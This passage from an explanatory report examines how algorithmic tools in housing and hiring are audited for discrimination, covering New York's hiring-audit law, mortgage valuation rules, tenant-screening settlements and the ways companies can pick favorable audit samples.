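2. Train many models with different inputs, settings or weights.
3. Compare them on data kept out of training.
4. Test the best candidate again on fresh data, because the best of many models may have been lucky.

The search can succeed because many different models may be almost equally accurate. Chien and colleagues cite research in which the most accurate models differed in their racial or other disparities.

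Companies object that such a search might never end. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) quotes a financial services blog's complaint that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed," and responds with a statistical procedure for showing that a company has searched enough.

Researchers and litigants also disagree about how much performance a company may have to give up. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. *Statistical Guarantees* requires only equal performance overall. Homeowners suing State Farm over its claims processing asked whether there were "substantially equally or more valid" methods, which seems to allow a small loss. Laufer, Raghavan and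 Barocas (2024) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely quantitative definition will work and that courts need a standard of "reasonableness."

Suppose another score would let a landlord with 600 apartments accept 50 more Black applicants but lead to three more evictions a year. At $5,000 each, the evictions would cost $15,000 a year, or $25 per apartment. This score would not qualify under the strict definition if it were even slightly less accurate for either group. A court applying a reasonableness standard could weigh the added cost against the 50 additional acceptances.

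These definitions don't help if accuracy is measured against the wrong target. In the made-up audit, the score trained on unpaid rent doubles the number of filings, so a search that measured performance by filings would discard it. In the health-care study, the model trained on chronic conditions captured 12.1% of costs rather than 16.5%, so a search based on cost would have discarded it too. The company and the auditor therefore have to agree on the goal before the search starts.

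Changing the inputs instead of the target can reduce the harm, although the score would still predict eviction filings. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which biased labels did more damage when the other inputs strongly indicated a person's group, and removing some of those inputs helped.

### Does bank guidance cover the choice of target?

Banks have their own methods for checking models, and many apply them to AVMs. On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The current version is in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

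Reviewing a model's "conceptual soundness" means assessing its design, construction and early testing. The design includes "key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, and data selection." The guidance also recommends starting with a clear statement of purpose and comparing the model's outputs with real-world outcomes.

The choice of target is plainly a key modeling decision, although the guidance does not mention it by name. If a bank says its AVM should estimate what a home would sell for, a reviewer can ask why the developers trained it on appraisals. The principles also apply to vendor models, although the guidance acknowledges that a vendor may not reveal its code, data or method.

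However, a bank could define a model's purpose so narrowly that any target would fit. For example, a model whose stated purpose is to predict appraisals will pass if it does so accurately. The guidance also defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences," so a reviewer may have little reason to object to an error that harms borrowers but costs the bank nothing.

The guidance is not enforceable either. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says regulators will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

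The AVM rule still applies to lenders of every size, but it doesn't require them to review a model's target. The bank guidance doesn't cover tenant screening companies or county assessors.

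## Have required audits worked in practice?

A required audit works if companies carry it out, the audit finds real faults, and the companies then fix the model. Little public evidence exists on any of these points for housing models. The best-studied comparable case is a New York City law on hiring algorithms that took effect in July 2023.

### What is public about housing models?

The AVM rule in the Federal Register has required lenders to test random samples since October 2025. No results from lenders, regulators or independent testers appear to be public. Lenders may well be testing, but the rule doesn't require them to publish the results.

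Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release*, SafeRent can score voucher holders only after an outside validation. A similar condition applies when it passes on other companies' screening scores. These restrictions had to take effect by March 2025, but no validated score appears to be public. SafeRent may never have asked for a validation, or a score may have failed one, but outsiders can't tell which.

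TechEquity Collaborative (2023) complained that outsiders can't see how screening companies audit their scores, and published audits or impact assessments are still hard to find. AVM companies such as Veros and HouseCanary have published studies of their own models, but they chose the tests themselves.

The clearest success in housing came from an investigation that no law required. After testers found that Tenant Turner let landlords block voucher holders from booking tours, the company removed the feature before it settled, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance.

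### How many New York employers published an audit?

New York's Local Law 144 requires employers who screen applicants with certain automated tools to hire an independent auditor each year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule, although the law itself sets no minimum.

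In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore buy the same tool, and one can avoid the audit by saying that a manager's opinion counts for more. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check such claims, so the researchers could not calculate how many employers were violating the law.

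*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered." It also describes the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of "very large online platforms." It would be harder for a platform to dispute its size than for an employer to dispute how much weight a manager gives a score.

Employers also had a reason to hide bad results, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the audits that employers did post, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8.

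Suppose 200 employers audit their tools and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 20 employers with good results post their audits and only one with bad results does, about 95% of the posted audits will show a ratio of 0.8 or higher.

### What did the published audits miss?

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analyzed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so the audits did find possible faults. This can be consistent with the earlier count of nine low ratios, because the reports in that study averaged about 30 ratios each and a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%.

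Many of the audits had too little data to rule out larger disparities. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of white applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not report their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool recommended none of them, the true rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6.

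Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios reported. They acknowledge that the assumption behind this calculation is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

The law allows auditors to use invented test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports relied on it instead of real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results didn't reflect how the tool treats people.

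The law also lets an employer post an audit that pools data from many employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooling can hide adverse impact in individual positions. The study uses records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Overall, the company's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of the positions with enough data to examine separately showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

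Bana illustrated the problem for a trade magazine with a model that favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs (Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Suppose the model recommends 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. The ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate is 1 when the jobs are pooled, but 0.67 in finance.

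Only about 40% of the applicants in the pymetrics data reported their race, so the study also has missing data. It is still much better evidence than the earlier work. The company's own researchers had found no problem in pooled results, and an outside study that pymetrics funded had inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact.

None of these tests checked whether the model was trained to predict the right thing. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in its own database. The employer presumably wants people who will do the job well, but the model scores applicants by how much their gameplay resembles that of current employees. An impact ratio can't reveal this mismatch, since even choosing applicants by coin toss would give a ratio close to 1 for every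 large group.

### Who enforced the law, and did the tools change?

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

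These 17 cases were possible violations of the audit law, not findings that the tools discriminated. But they show that even the posted audits got little scrutiny. The agency relied on complaints, but few applicants could know enough to complain. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, which include interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools.

There is little evidence that the law changed the tools. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, which helps only its New York applicants. Another had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and the researchers could not find out whether it had also stopped using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell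 whether a ratio differed because the vendor had changed the tool.

### Would a housing audit law do better?

A tenant screening law modeled on the New York law would probably fail in the same way. A landlord who turns away nearly everyone below a cutoff could say that the score was only one factor. Legislators could prevent this by requiring an audit of every score sold for tenant screening, however landlords use it. Pooling data from different landlords would also be a problem, because they set different cutoffs and a national average could hide the buildings where a score excludes the most people. Missing data on race would be a bigger problem than in hiring, because auditors would often have to infer race.

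AVMs are better suited to required audits than hiring tools are. Mortgage lenders already have to record applicants' race, and the AVM rule's coverage depends mainly on the type of loan and what the lender uses the estimate for. Auditors can also compare valuations with later sale prices, while employers rarely have an independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job. The AVM rule is weaker than the New York law on disclosure, though, because the public doesn't get even a summary of the results.

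Like the AVM rule, New York's law places the duty on the company that uses the model. According to *Null Compliance*, employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data.

### What can auditors learn with different access?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Zaccour and colleagues describe several levels of access, from querying a model to inspecting its inner workings. The table applies similar levels to a tenant screening score.

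| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing one fact, such as a voucher, changes the score | How many real applicants it affects |
| Total approvals and rejections by group | The size of a disparity | Whether the score predicts unpaid rent |
| Each applicant's score and later rent payments | How well the score predicts rent, for each group | Whether a different target would do better |
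| Code, training data and design documents | The target, the loss function and the effect of changing them | How landlords use the score |

Outsiders often can't get even the first level of access. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023) explain in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* that researchers can collect data from a public website but usually have no technical way to reach a bank's or an employer's model. A US court ruled in March 2020 that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites is not a crime. Companies can still threaten to sue, and many researchers can't afford to defend themselves even if they would win. The ruling may reassure people who test a rental website, but they would still need a credit file to test a screening score.

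### Could audits work like financial audits?

Investors rely on financial audits because independent accountants check a company's books against shared standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar audits for algorithms. An accredited auditor would check a system against fixed, public criteria, decide whether it passes, and publish at least part of the result. If the audited company pays the auditor, the audits would need strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as banning auditors from selling the company other services, making them liable for false assurances, or letting the government choose them.

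Stricter rules would address a weakness in New York's required audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor reported tools as passing even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Lam and colleagues prefer that the company run the tests and the auditor verify them, partly because auditors may be poor judges of tests they ran themselves. This is also cheaper for a company that already has an internal audit team. But unless the criteria specify what to test against, the company makes that choice, which is the most important one. The researchers are all affiliated with BABL AI, which has sold audits under the New York law, so they have a financial interest in a larger market for such audits.

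Accountants have worked out over decades how to count revenue, but there is no agreed standard for what makes a tenant score valid. Following the model of financial auditing can make auditors more honest and consistent, but someone still has to write that standard. One that required only accuracy would let a company pass by testing its score against eviction filings instead of rent received. A better standard would require companies to publish how well their scores predict rent received, separately for tenants with and without vouchers.

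### Comparing four ways to check a model

| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who sees the results | Public record in housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by the vendor | Vendor | Whoever the vendor chooses | Veros and HouseCanary reported no racial bias in their own AVMs |
| Validation under a settlement | An evaluator that both sides accept | Depends on the settlement | No validated SafeRent score found |
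| Examination by a regulator | Lender, subject to the regulator's review | Usually only the lender and the regulator | No results found under the AVM rule |
| Public code and data | Anyone | Everyone | Researchers measured regressivity in Cook County's model, and the assessor added a correction to the code as an option |

Public code has the best record of the four, though the evidence comes from a single county, and two of the researchers worked for the assessor. Publishing code suits property tax because the government owns the model and home sales provide a benchmark. A screening company could publish its formula but not its applicants' credit files, which outsiders need to test a score properly.

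Regulators can demand private records, so they could in principle audit commercial models more thoroughly than anyone else. In New York, however, an agency had the documents and still missed most of the problems. Two commenters on the AVM rule proposed standard reports, which, if published, would let outsiders check the regulator's work as well as the lender's.

The pymetrics study suggests another way to audit tenant scores. The company gave researchers individual records under a nondisclosure agreement and had no power to edit or veto their findings. The researchers found disparities that the company's own published analysis had missed. But pymetrics agreed to this voluntarily, and the access expired at the end of 2025. A law or settlement could impose the same terms on a company that would otherwise refuse.

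### Cost, secrecy, privacy and gaming

Most of the work in an audit concerns the vendor's model, so one audit could serve all of the vendor's customers if it reported results separately for different markets and cutoffs. Sharing audits this way could address small lenders' and landlords' objection that they can't afford them. Poorly designed disclosure creates extra work for outsiders. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and transcribing New York's audits because employers posted them in different places and formats, and sometimes replaced old ones. They recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a ban on overwriting past results.

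An auditor can compare tenant screening scores with rent payments without seeing the formula, so vendors' worries about trade secrets need not prevent an audit. The pymetrics agreement shows that researchers can protect confidential information without giving up their independence. It is also hard to argue that what a model is trained to predict is a secret when Findigs advertises that it trains on rent payments.

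The privacy objection is more serious, because the most useful audits need individual records. Companies can release totals with small random errors added, a method called differential privacy, but this works badly for small groups. If a landlord accepted 1,800 of 3,000 applicants, an error of three barely changes the rate. If the landlord accepted 18 of 30 voucher holders, the same error could make the rate look like 50% or 70%. Zaccour and colleagues note that artificial records that imitate the real ones can also lose unusual cases, which are more likely to involve minorities. Audits are more reliable when approved auditors use the real records in a secure setting, though people must then trust the auditors.

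Companies can also game an audit by choosing favorable data. Suppose a model's true impact ratio is 0.78 and each test sample estimates it with a standard error of 0.03. One sample has about a 25% chance of showing a ratio above 0.8. A company that draws five independent samples and publishes the best has a 77% chance. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the sample after the company has finalized the model, and by reporting every test. For an AVM, recording estimates before homes are listed gives similar protection.
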